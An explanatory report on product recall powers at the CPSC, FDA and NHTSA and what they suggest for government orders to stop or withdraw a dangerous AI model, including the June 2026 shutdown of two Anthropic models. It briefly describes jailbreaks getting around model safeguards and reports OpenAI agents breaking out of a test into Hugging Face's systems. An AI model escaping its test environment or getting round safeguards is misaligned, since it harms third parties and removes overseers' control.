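# Product recall powers and what governments can order when told of a dangerous AI model

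## What a recall power consists of, and what it means to notify a government about an AI model

In a product recall, a company repairs, replaces, refunds, takes back or disables a dangerous product that has already reached its users. A recall power is a government body's legal authority to make the company do this. Regulators of consumer goods, cars and medical devices have held such powers for decades. The question of whether similar powers exist for artificial intelligence, or should, became a practical one in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export-control law to force two of Anthropic's AI models offline.

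Suppose millions of people use an AI model that has been on the market for some months. An outside evaluator, who tests models for dangerous abilities, finds that it can guide a moderately skilled person through making a biological weapon. Engineers at the developer, the company that trained the model and decides who may use it, repeat the test and get the same result. They cannot train the ability out without ruining the model, and every filter they try lets some of this guidance through. Someone then tells the government. What can the government order the developer to do?

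When told of a dangerous AI model, the US government can order very little under any law that Congress wrote for that purpose. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) observes that there is no federal regime for stopping AI systems, and that state AI statutes require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no official the power to halt a system. He reviewed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The European Commission, by contrast, has been able to act since 2 August 2026 under a statute that explicitly mentions recalling a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found only in the European Union a process that leads from assessing a model to enforceable follow-up.

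### The six parts

Recall powers differ considerably between industries, but they usually have the same six parts: a duty to report, a power to investigate, a legal test for danger, an order to stop supply, a remedy for products already sold, and a check that the company carried out the order. American consumer-product law is a convenient example because section 15 of the Consumer Product Safety Act contains five of the six. The Act is available on govinfo, the US government's site for published law.

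A duty to report obliges a company that learns of a hazard to tell the regulator. Section 15 places this duty on every manufacturer, distributor and retailer with information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product has a dangerous defect or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. They must report "immediately" to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The CPSC takes that to mean within 24 hours, and allows a company that is unsure whether it has anything reportable about ten working days to find out, according to its *Product Safety Planning, Reporting, and Recall Handbook* (2021). A company must report even if it cannot identify the defect or its cause. That rule would matter a great deal for AI, because developers can often show that a model does something without being able to explain how.

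A power to investigate lets a regulator demand the facts behind the report. Without it, the regulator knows only what the company chose to disclose. CPSC staff ask for test reports, design documents, complaint records and samples of the product. Section 15 does not contain this power. For an AI model, the counterparts would be evaluation records and access to the model, probably including a version with its protections removed. Perez wants supervising authorities and independent evaluators to have enforceable access to the evidence on which a stop must be based.

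The legal test for danger is the standard that those facts must meet before the regulator can order anything. Section 15 requires a "substantial product hazard", which is either a breach of a safety rule that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public, or a defect that creates such a risk because of its pattern, the number of defective products sold, the severity of the risk, "or otherwise". The CPSC illustrates the word "defect" with a kitchen knife. A knife has to be sharp to be useful, so its sharpness is not necessarily a defect even though people cut themselves, but a blade or handle that tends to break may be one. One of the harder questions in the subject is whether a model's ability to find vulnerabilities in software is more like the knife's sharpness or a handle that breaks.

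An order to stop supply, or stop-sale order, bars the company from selling or distributing the product until it has dealt with the hazard. The CPSC can order a company to stop distributing a product and to tell everyone else who handles it to do the same, normally after a hearing. Some regulators can also forbid people from using the product. In March 2019, as Perez recounts, the Federal Aviation Administration barred American operators from flying the Boeing 737 MAX, effective immediately, within days of the second crash and before anyone had established the cause. An emergency order is a binding instruction like this one, which takes effect before a full hearing or trial.

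The remedy is what the maker must do for people who already have the product. Section 15 lists repair, replacement with an equivalent product that lacks the defect, and a refund, less an allowance for use if the buyer has had the product for a year or more. Companies could choose among these until Congress amended the section in 2008, and the Commission now decides which one a company must provide. Nobody knows how to repair the weapons-capable model, so a regulator working from this list would have to order a replacement, perhaps with an older and weaker model, or a refund.

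The last part of a recall power is a check on the company's corrective work. A company under a section 15 order must submit a plan, which the Commission approves in writing. The Commission can amend a plan that is not working, and it can withdraw its approval if the company falls substantially short of its obligations. The company may not distribute the product after approval is withdrawn. In aviation, the check comes when aircraft return to service, and the 737 MAX returned only after the FAA had specified the corrective work that every aircraft needed "before further flight".

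A government may hold some of these parts without the others. American states that require developers to report but cannot halt a model have some of the first part and none of the fourth. The June 2026 order was nearly the reverse, because it imposed a stop without a published test for danger. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's complaint about the order, which is that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI (the most capable general models of their time) but no coherent framework for when to use it.

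### Voluntary, negotiated and ordered recalls

A recall does not need an order, and the CPSC's handbook is mostly written on the assumption that there will not be one. The CPSC encourages purely voluntary recalls, in which the company decides for itself, through a program called Fast-Track. If a company stops sales immediately, agrees to announce the recall publicly, submits a full report and proposes an adequate plan, CPSC staff do not make a preliminary determination that its product is a substantial hazard.

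In a negotiated recall, a company agrees to recall a product because it expects to be ordered to otherwise. Typically the staff have investigated and made that preliminary determination. It is preliminary because only the Commission itself, after a hearing, can formally find that a product is defective and hazardous. Once the Commission has started proceedings for an order, it can ask a federal court to halt distribution for up to thirty days at a time while the proceedings continue. A company facing months of this may well prefer to settle.

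Either the Commission, after a hearing, or a court can order a recall. Under Section 12 of the same Act, also on govinfo, a federal district court can order public notice, recall, repair, replacement or refund for "imminently hazardous" products, those that present an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. Once the Commission has filed a Section 12 case, it can also issue its own orders without the usual hearing.

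The word "voluntary" on a recall notice is weak evidence that the company was willing to recall the product. CPSC's *Guidelines and Requirements for Mandatory Recall Notices*, a proposed rule, uses "mandatory" only for recalls that the Commission or a court has ordered, and it classifies a recall that results from a settlement with staff as voluntary.

The same ambiguity has already appeared in AI. In June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of its model GPT-5.6 under protest, at the government's request. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements. But the delay became public two weeks after the Commerce Department had shown what it could do to Anthropic, and people at OpenAI had very likely noticed. This was a postponed release rather than a recall, but in both situations a company bargains knowing that the government could issue an order.

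### Models, safeguards and the off switch

The AI models at issue here are very large files of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts them using huge quantities of text and other data until the model's outputs are good enough. Because engineers don't write in each ability individually, a developer may learn that a model can do something only by testing for it, and sometimes only after release.

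Safeguards limit what users can get out of a model. Some are in the weights, such as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model, such as classifiers, which are programs that screen what goes in or comes out. Neither kind necessarily removes the underlying capability. Anthropic's June 2026 release is a clear example, because the company released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The public got Claude Fable 5, the same model behind classifiers. According to Perez, these classifiers diverted requests touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets around a model's safeguards. Michelle Lopes Maldonado recounts in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the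 government said it had learned of a jailbreak before the June order.

A warning about a model can describe two quite different problems. If someone reports a jailbreak, a safeguard has failed, and the developer may be able to patch it. If the report is that the model can help build a weapon and that no known safeguard reliably keeps users from getting that help, no patch is available, and the only options are to leave the model in use, withdraw it, or disable a large part of what it does.

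How completely a developer can withdraw a model depends on where the model file is stored. A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet without holding a copy, so the developer can restrict it in many ways. According to Anadolu's explainer *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill now before Congress would require large developers to maintain some of these, including refusing new requests, blocking suspicious accounts, cutting the model's computing power, disabling single capabilities and shutting the model down entirely. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) had already urged developers to build the capacity to quickly remove model features, or entire models, from broad access.

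Switching off a hosted model ends both its supply and its use, for every user at once. A toaster recall, by contrast, has to find the toasters already in people's kitchens even after the manufacturer stops shipping them. The difficulty with a hosted model is the effect on people who depend on it. Maldonado notes that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline. The bill's sponsors have at least recognised this problem, since developers could have to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

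An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a drive anyone can buy. Once other people have copied them, an order to the developer can stop further downloads from the developer's own site but can do very little else. Maldonado concludes that such models "cannot be recalled once released" and that any checks on them should come before publication.

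Even after shutting off a hosted model, the developer still has the file, could keep running the model internally, and could have the file stolen. *The Closing Window* describes verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem, so a regulator that ordered the file destroyed could not reliably confirm that no copy survived. For the most dangerous models, the paper calls for at least monitoring what the developer runs and watching for theft of the weights. Of the six parts, the stop order is easy to carry out, but checking compliance with it is difficult.

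When a model works as an agent, acting on other computers through tools and accounts instead of just answering questions, stopping it in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm and identify what was missing where someone could have stopped the system but did not. It was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and agents. Classification by language models is imprecise, but the split is plausible. It suggests that a legal power to order a stop would do less for agents than for chatbots unless developers also had to build systems that they can stop.

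### What notification does

Notifying a government means telling one of its bodies about a hazard, whether or not a law requires it. Notification alone does not compel anyone to act. Even in consumer law, where the agency receiving a report has real powers, CPSC staff conclude that many reported products need no corrective action. A notification matters because it can trigger the other parts of a recall power. Where those parts do not exist, an official who receives one can only make phone calls and try to use unrelated statutes.

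The warning will not always come from the company. Section 15 binds manufacturers, distributors and retailers but not independent testing laboratories, so the evaluator who found the weapons capability would be reporting it voluntarily even under a statute copied from consumer law. Before the June 2026 order, the concerns reached the White House through Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. A victim may also report an incident without knowing who is responsible. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face shut the attackers out but could not identify them. By Perez's account, four days passed before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own, and a notice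 sent during that time could not have named a model.

The United States has never had a general federal duty to report a dangerous capability as such. President Biden's 2023 executive order set up a scheme for the Commerce Department to collect the results of developers' adversarial tests on powerful models, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that even while the order was in force, companies did not have to perform specific evaluations or report the emergence of particular capabilities.

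Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Consumer law addresses some of these by barring the CPSC from publicly releasing section 15 reports except in listed circumstances, such as after the agency has accepted a remedial plan in writing. Maldonado wants similar confidentiality for reports of severe AI vulnerabilities. She also fears that companies will be less open if the government responds to openness with recalls. She is probably right, but this seems as good a reason to make reporting compulsory as to make the government's response gentler.

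### The main positions

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that current proposals are dangerously unclear about who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified. There is also a more basic disagreement about whether a shutdown power is the right tool.

- An agency should be able to order a shutdown: this is the position of Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, whose AI Kill Switch Act, announced in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security and was still in a House committee on 26 November 2026, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
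- Only a court should be able to, much as a federal judge decides whether a consumer product is imminently hazardous; Anthropic's call for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts" leans a little this way, though an agency with good procedures would satisfy it too.
- The check belongs before release, which is where Maldonado would put any evaluation of open-weight models, and where Adam Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, thinks the Trump administration has already arrived with a "de facto" licensing system whose rules it has not published.
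- No new power is needed, or at least not this one: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that a government-mandated kill switch is unlikely to stop the emergencies it is meant for and "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways".

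## Recalls of consumer products and medical devices

The CPSC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, medical devices and most food, can both compel a company to recall a product. The CPSC normally has to offer the company a hearing before it can impose a recall. With a dangerous medical device, the FDA instead starts by ordering the maker to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it, and hears the maker's objections afterwards, within ten days. This power doesn't cover most medicines, so the FDA has to ask companies to recall them.

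### How a hazard reaches the CPSC

Under section 15, a company must report not only defects but also products that break a safety rule or fall short of a voluntary industry standard on which the CPSC has relied. The CPSC also requires reports of certain lawsuits, and of incidents in which a child chokes on a small part of a toy and dies, suffers serious injury, stops breathing or needs medical treatment. A company must report a defect even if the product has not yet hurt anyone.

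A company that is unsure whether it must report gets ten working days to investigate. After that, the CPSC presumes that the company knows everything a reasonable and diligent investigation would have found, so it cannot protect itself by not investigating. The CPSC's staff advise companies to report when in doubt. A company does not have to report if it actually knows that someone else has adequately informed the CPSC, but confidentiality rules generally stop the agency from confirming this, and a company that isn't sure must file its own report.

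The U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* section makes it unlawful for a company to fail to report, and the next section sets a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each knowing violation. Each unit of the product can count as a separate violation, up to $15 million for a related series. Both amounts are before adjustment for inflation. They are small for a large manufacturer, although the CPSC also warns of criminal penalties. An employer may not fire or otherwise retaliate against workers for telling the government about what they reasonably believe is a violation.

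After receiving a report, CPSC staff must decide whether the product meets the "substantial product hazard" test. They usually argue this product by product, but section 15 also lets the Commission declare by rule that any product with (or without) some readily observable characteristic is a substantial product hazard. The Commission can do this if a voluntary standard deals effectively with that characteristic and most of the industry follows the standard. Staff then have to show only that the product fits the description. The text on govinfo explicitly states that the Commission does not have to weigh the costs of a recall against its benefits before finding a hazard in either case.

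### A hearing before the order

A company can insist on a formal hearing before a recall order, under the same federal rules that govern other trials inside agencies. Consumers and consumer organisations may also take part. The presiding official must pass any settlement offer on to the Commission, unless it is clearly frivolous or repeats an earlier one.

The Commission's case against Amazon shows how long this can take. In July 2021 the CPSC filed an administrative complaint over carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm, hair dryers without protection against electrocution, and children's sleepwear that did not meet flammability standards. Outside sellers sold these products through Fulfilled by Amazon, a service in which Amazon stores, packs and ships their goods. According to Engadget's *Amazon wants the Consumer Product Safety Commission deemed 'unconstitutional'*, Amazon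 had already warned buyers and offered them store credit, but the CPSC wanted it to do more. Amazon argued that it was a "third-party logistics provider", more like a delivery company than a distributor, and so had no duty to recall anything.

An administrative law judge, who conducts trials inside an agency, found that Amazon was a distributor. On 29 July 2024 the commissioners adopted that finding in a decision that, according to the CPSC, was unanimous and covered more than 400,000 products. Amazon did not yet have to pay refunds, because it first had to propose plans for notifying buyers and getting the products out of their homes. The CPSC issued its *Decision and Order Approving Notification and Action Plan* on 16 January 2025, and the order took effect ten days later. According to the CPSC's *Amazon Ordered to Implement Notification and Refund Remedies*, it required Amazon to notify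 purchasers and the public and to offer refunds as an incentive to destroy the products. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2025) says the case took more than three and a half years of work.

Amazon then sued, objecting that the CPSC had "granted itself summary judgment" and had pursued a single company when it could have written a rule for everyone (Amazon, 2025). It also argued that letting the president remove commissioners only for neglect or malfeasance was unconstitutional. On 24 November 2026, more than five years after the CPSC's complaint against Amazon, a federal court in Maryland ruled for the agency, as reported in Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026).

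That is a long time to leave a carbon monoxide detector that fails to sound an alarm in someone's home, even if the owner has been emailed a warning. The case was probably slower than most because the parties were mainly disputing a new legal question about online marketplaces, rather than whether the products were dangerous. But any new recall statute, including one for AI, would invite the same kind of dispute about whom it covers. Amazon's complaint about fairness also has some basis, since the commissioners who authorise a case later decide it. The hearing before an administrative law judge is partly meant to address this.

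The CPSC can act faster by going to court. Under section 12, set out on govinfo, it can sue the company, the product, or both. A suit against the product asks a federal court to seize and condemn the goods, wherever they are. The Commission can file even while a slower section 15 case is under way, and the judge can grant temporary relief. If the court decides that the product is not imminently hazardous, the Commission must rescind any stop-distribution or public-notice order it issued without a hearing. The court's review therefore serves much of the purpose of that hearing. Section 12 covers only risks that are imminent as well as unreasonable, and many serious defects injure people only occasionally over several years.

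### What the CPSC may tell the public

The Commission might want to warn the public before it can order a recall, but Section 6(b) makes this hard when the warning would let people readily identify the manufacturer. The U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information* provisions usually require the Commission to send the company a summary at least 15 days beforehand and let it comment. The Commission must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate and that releasing it is fair. If the company claims that a document is inaccurate and the Commission still wants to publish it, the Commission must give the company at least five more days' notice, during which the company can ask a federal court to block the release.

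Section 15 reports get even more protection. The Commission cannot publish one without a written settlement, a formal complaint, the company's consent, or a published finding that public health and safety requires disclosure on shorter notice. This restriction does not apply if the Commission has filed a section 12 suit or has reasonable cause to believe that the product breaks a safety rule. If the Commission publishes something inaccurate, it must publish a retraction in much the same way as it published the original statement.

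Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has long campaigned against these rules. In *Delay and Secrecy*, written for the group, Gregg calls the process laborious and argues that it delays critical safety information. The public-health exceptions weaken this argument only a little. The Commission can shorten the wait by publishing a finding, but it has to be confident enough in its evidence to defend that finding, and early in an investigation it often won't be. Defenders of secrecy usually argue that companies report more readily when their reports aren't publicized.

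### What a voluntary recall binds people to do

Most companies never reach a hearing. A company that chooses the Fast-Track program instead must have a corrective plan ready to carry out within 20 working days, according to CPSC's *Fast Track Questions*. The plan must offer a full refund, or a repair or replacement that the company has fully tested and can support with technical documentation. It must also include a joint press release with the CPSC, posters for shops, notices on the company's website, letters to everyone in the distribution chain, and an approved system for getting the products back.

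A voluntary recall also legally binds people who never agreed to it. Once a manufacturer has undertaken one in consultation with the CPSC, and the CPSC has announced it, no one may sell the product. The ban also applies to sellers who knew or should have known of the recall, and companies may not export the product for sale abroad. A shop with a recalled heater in its stockroom therefore cannot legally sell it, even though no regulator has ordered anything.

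The recall of Samsung's Galaxy Note7 phone in 2016 was voluntary in this sense. After some batteries caught fire, Samsung began its own exchange programme in early September, and on 15 September it announced a formal recall with the CPSC of about one million phones in the United States. Some replacement phones also caught fire, and on 13 October the recall grew to about 1.9 million phones, including the replacements. The Department of Transportation banned the Note7 from aircraft by emergency order the same week.

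Some owners kept their phones despite the recall. Samsung first sent out an update that limited the battery to 60 percent of its charge. In December, after owners had returned about 93 percent of the American phones, it announced another update that would stop the rest from charging. Verizon, one of the largest American mobile networks, at first refused to distribute this second update because it did not want to leave people unable to call for help in an emergency over the holidays. It sent the update out in January 2017.

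The Note7 is one of the closest consumer-product precedents for switching off a product remotely. It was a fairly gentle case, because Samsung offered refunds and exchanges for months before disabling any phones, and a phone is easy to replace. Even so, a company that had not made the phone was able to delay the shutdown for a few weeks on behalf of the people who still depended on it.

### The CPSC since 2025

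The CPSC, which would use these powers, is now smaller and more directly under the president's control. The law provides for up to five commissioners, no more than three from one party. In May 2025 President Trump removed the three Democrats without citing a cause. A district court briefly reinstated them, but the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the firings in September 2026, after the Supreme Court had allowed the president to fire members of another independent agency at will. The district judge closed the case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). The protection against removal that Amazon had objected to now has little effect.

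The firings left two Republicans, Peter Feldman and Douglas Dziak. The Consumer Product Safety Act allows two commissioners to act as a quorum for only six months. Mondaq's *No Quorum No More?* (2026) describes how the two men used that period to delegate nearly all of the agency's authority to the chairman, a post Feldman held in an acting capacity. Dziak resigned in August 2025, and Feldman ran the agency as its only commissioner for about a year. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions*, written during that time, noted that no court had yet ruled on whether the delegation was lawful. A company contesting a recall order from that year could have argued that the delegation was unlawful.

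The Commission regained a quorum on 8 September 2026. CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026) records that Karen Sessions had taken office in August and that Brien Lorenze, previously the agency's executive director, joined that day. Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Nominates Peter Feldman To Serve As CPSC Chairman And Commissioner* (2026) reports that on 10 November the president nominated Feldman as permanent chairman and for a new seven-year term. Two seats on the Commission remain empty.

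The CPSC's budget and staff have shrunk as well. Its last full-year appropriation from Congress, for fiscal year 2024, was about $151 million, when it had roughly 545 employees. For 2026 the agency asked for $135 million and 459 employees, in line with a White House proposal to move its functions into the Department of Health and Human Services, which only Congress can approve. People disagree about the effects. Feldman claims "record-setting results" in enforcement, while Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* reports that former staff fear the agency is weaker than ever. Both could be right, because an agency can announce many recalls of cheap imported goods and still lack the lawyers and engineers to take on a company like Amazon.

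### Medical devices: the order comes first

The FDA's reporting rules for devices depend more on events. A manufacturer or importer must report information that reasonably suggests that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it recurred. Under FDA regulations (21 CFR part 806), a company that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must tell the FDA within ten working days of starting. The FDA therefore often learns of a recall from a company that has already begun it.

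Section 518 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (codified as *Notification and other remedies*) gives the FDA three kinds of order. The newest is the recall power, which Congress added in 1990 and which works in two steps. If the FDA finds "a reasonable probability" that a device would cause "serious, adverse health consequences or death", it must first order the company to stop distributing the device immediately, notify health professionals and the hospitals and clinics that use it, and instruct them to stop using it. The statute uses the word "shall", so the FDA has no discretion to wait once it has made the finding.

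The company then gets an informal hearing within ten days of the order. The hearing covers both the order itself and whether the FDA should also require a recall. If the grounds for the order are inadequate, the FDA must cancel it. If the FDA decides on a recall, it amends the order, sets a timetable and requires regular progress reports. The FDA's procedural rules, *21 CFR Part 810*, follow the same sequence. A company that doesn't want a hearing can instead ask in writing for changes to the order, according to Informa's *FDA’s Present Authority To Require Post-Market Corrective Action*. Refusing to comply with a section 518 order is a prohibited act under the U.S. Code.

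The two procedures place the risk of harm on different people. If the FDA is wrong about a device, the maker loses perhaps ten days of sales and some of its reputation, and patients may go without something they needed. If the CPSC is right about a product and the company contests it, buyers may live with the hazard for years unless a judge steps in. The procedures presumably differ partly because the FDA's stop order is limited to devices likely to kill or seriously harm someone, whereas section 15 also covers much less serious hazards. The CPSC's section 12 has a test closer to the FDA's and also allows action before a full hearing, but a court makes the first decision.

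Even the FDA's recall order has limits that the CPSC's does not. It may not require the recall of a device from individuals. The statute does not include a reason, but patients cannot simply send back a device such as a pacemaker. The FDA must instead ensure that the people at risk are notified. The order also may not extend to hospitals if removing the device would endanger health more than leaving it in use. This is a sensible rule for any product that people depend on, and American consumer law has nothing quite like it.

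The other two kinds of order are older and come with more conditions. The FDA can order a company to notify doctors, patients and others if a device presents "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health" and no more practicable means would remove the risk. After an informal hearing, it can also order a plan for repair, replacement or refund if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the device was not properly designed or manufactured by the state of the art at the time, and that the risk did not come from someone else's careless installation, maintenance or use. The FDA can therefore make a company stop selling a device that met the state of the art when it was made, but it cannot order a refund for that device under this section.

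### The Philips breathing machines

The largest recent test of section 518 began in June 2021, when Philips voluntarily recalled ventilators and sleep apnoea machines because their sound-dampening foam could break down and users might inhale particles or gases. Philips eventually put the number of affected machines at about 5.5 million worldwide. FDA inspectors later found that the company had corresponded with its foam supplier about degradation as early as 2015.

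Philips began this recall without an FDA order, but the FDA was unhappy with how the company carried it out. Months later, many patients had not heard of the recall, and many who had were still waiting for a replacement. In March 2022, nine months into the recall, the FDA ordered Philips to notify patients and others properly. In May 2022 it proposed a second order, which would require a plan to repair or replace the machines or refund their price, and offered Philips the hearing that the statute requires. The dispute ended in April 2024 with a consent decree, which is a settlement that a court enforces. The decree restricted Philips's production and sale of new breathing machines in the United States until the company met a list of conditions.

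By the end of 2023, the FDA had received more than 116,000 reports linking Philips breathing machines to foam breakdown or suspected breakdown, including 561 reports of deaths. Such a report does not establish that the machine caused the death, and Philips has pointed to later testing that found serious harm unlikely in most of the machines. Patients with sleep apnoea had to choose between using a machine that might be releasing particles and leaving a dangerous condition untreated. Some people on ventilators had no real choice. The FDA had the power to stop distribution immediately, but patients most needed working replacements, and no order could produce millions of those quickly.

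### Drugs, food and tobacco

The FDA has no general power to order a drug recall, so it cannot order one for an ordinary blood-pressure pill. Congress has granted the agency recall powers one product category at a time. They cover medical devices, food, tobacco, biological products such as vaccines, and, since 2018, controlled substances such as opioids.

Under the U.S. Code's *Mandatory recall authority* provisions, the FDA first gives a company the chance to stop distributing a food and recall it voluntarily. If the company does not, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately, with a hearing to follow within two days. Tobacco harms people even when it works as intended. Under the tobacco recall provision, published on govinfo, the FDA can act only on a defect "not ordinarily contained in tobacco products on the market" that would cause serious harm or death, so it cannot use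 this power to recall ordinary cigarettes for the deaths they normally cause.

For other drugs, the FDA has to ask the company for a recall. It can also publish a warning and classify the recall by how dangerous the drug is. If the company refuses, the agency can ask a court to seize the drug or forbid its sale, or it can begin withdrawing the approval the company needs to sell it. In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo, a drug company, to withdraw its opioid painkiller Opana ER because people were injecting it and spreading HIV and hepatitis C. The FDA said it would move to withdraw approval if Endo refused, and Endo agreed the next month. A request is weaker when the company has no approval to lose. In 2013 NuVision, a Dallas pharmacy that mixed its own sterile drugs, refused a request to recall them, and the FDA responded by warning doctors not to use them.

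Drug companies usually comply when the FDA asks them to take a drug off the market, which suggests that an explicit recall power matters less when a regulator has other ways to remove a product. The FDA's request to Endo had force because the FDA had approved Opana ER and could withdraw that approval. A government official who asked an AI developer to withdraw a model would have no approval to revoke, so the Opana case is weak evidence that asking would be enough.

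### How often agencies give orders, and how many products come back

Compulsory recalls are rare at both agencies. The CPSC announces a few hundred recalls a year, and only a handful of contested cases have ended in a recall order since 2010. Companies start nearly all device recalls at the FDA. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 3,510 device recalls from 2005 through 2009, or about 700 a year, and the FDA has seldom had to use its 1990 power to order one. Its power to order food recalls, which dates from 2011, went unused until April 2018, when it ordered Triangle Pharmanaturals to recall products containing kratom, a plant-based drug, because of salmonella. The FDA had started the process twice in 2013, but both companies agreed to recall their products before it issued an order.

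Companies recall products because they fear an order, because they fear lawsuits, or because they don't want to hurt their customers, and it's impossible to tell from the numbers alone how much each motive matters. The two food cases from 2013 and the way the CPSC negotiates support the view that the threat of an order is the main reason. The record on drugs suggests that it isn't the only one.

Recalls, whether ordered or agreed, often fail to recover all the products already sold. CPSC figures presented in 2017 show that, in recalls from 2013 to 2016, companies corrected about 65 percent of recalled units overall but only about 6 percent of those already in consumers' hands. Most of the corrected units were still in warehouses and shops. The 6 percent figure may understate how many dangerous products are no longer in use, since people throw away cheap products without telling anyone. Hospitals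 are easier to trace than households, yet the Government Accountability Office found that even in the most serious device recalls, companies often could not correct or remove every device.

The Note7's return rate of more than 90 percent is exceptional by these standards. The phone was expensive, owners could get a full refund, the story was on the news for weeks, and both Samsung and the mobile networks could message the phones directly. A toaster's maker usually doesn't know who owns it, whereas a carmaker can look up owners in state registration records.

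## Vehicle recalls and repair by software update

When a car has a safety defect, American law requires the manufacturer to use those records to write to every registered owner it can find, and to fix the car for free. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, can order it to do both. Many defects are now in software, and some companies repair them by sending an update to every affected car. Of all ordinary recalls, this is the most similar to changing a hosted AI model. These updates do not always fix the problem. Tesla and the robotaxi company Waymo have both installed them on nearly all the affected cars and then had more of the same incidents.

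### From a report to an order

A manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must tell NHTSA and the vehicle owners. Under NHTSA's rules (49 CFR part 573), the manufacturer must file a report within five working days of that decision. The report must describe the defect and the planned remedy, estimate how many vehicles have the defect, and list the events that led to the decision.

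The deadline for reporting a defect runs from when the company itself decides that one exists, which is a weakness. NHTSA holds that a company can't postpone the deadline by declining to decide once it has the facts, but the agency may not discover the delay until much later. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million small cars because their ignition switches could slip out of position on the road and disable the airbags. Some of its employees had known of the problem for about a decade. GM paid a $35 million penalty, then the maximum, for reporting late, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

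NHTSA also receives complaints from drivers, and manufacturers must regularly send it data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims. Since 2021, a standing order has also required companies to report certain crashes that happen while a car is partly or fully driving itself.

If the data look worrying, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, in which it asks the manufacturer for documents and decides whether to investigate further. If it does, it begins an engineering analysis, which adds vehicle tests and a closer study of crashes. The process can be slow. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) records a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, that ran from October 2024 to March 2026. NHTSA wanted to know why the software failed to warn drivers when fog or glare kept the cameras from detecting hazards. According to the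 Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026), the agency then began an engineering analysis of nine crashes, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla replied that newer software would have prevented three of the nine. Software is often hard to investigate in this way because the version under study may already have been replaced on the road.

NHTSA can also drop an investigation without clearing the product. It saw little danger to drivers in Teslas that braked suddenly for no visible reason, so it stopped investigating them, but it added that this did not rule out a safety defect.

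When NHTSA investigators think they have found a defect, they usually ask the manufacturer for a recall, and the manufacturer usually agrees. If it refuses, NHTSA can make an initial decision that the defect exists. The U.S. Code's *Notification of defects and noncompliance* provisions require the agency to notify the manufacturer of that decision immediately. NHTSA also publishes the decision and lets the manufacturer and other interested people respond, in a much less formal proceeding than a CPSC hearing. If NHTSA finally decides there is a safety defect, it must order the manufacturer to notify owners and provide a remedy.

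Under the U.S. Code's *Notification procedures*, the letter to owners must describe the defect clearly, assess the risk, and explain how to get the free remedy. NHTSA's rules on these letters (49 CFR part 577) give the manufacturer 60 days after its report to send them. If no repair is ready by then, the manufacturer must still send a warning within the 60 days, and a second letter once the repair is ready.

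The U.S. Code's *Remedies for defects and noncompliance* section lets the manufacturer choose whether to repair the vehicle, replace it or refund its price less depreciation, whereas the CPSC makes this choice itself. A carmaker that chooses repair but can't do it adequately within a reasonable time must replace the vehicle or refund the owner. The law presumes that a repair has taken too long if it isn't done adequately within 60 days after the owner brings the car in. The remedy is free only if the first buyer bought the vehicle no more than 15 years before the notice.

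Dealers may not deliver a new vehicle under recall until it is repaired, and large rental companies may not rent out an unrepaired recalled vehicle. The U.S. Code's *Defects and noncompliance found before sale to purchaser* provisions require the manufacturer to buy back vehicles that dealers have not yet sold, or to supply the parts and pay for the repair. Federal law does not prohibit selling a used car with an unrepaired defect.

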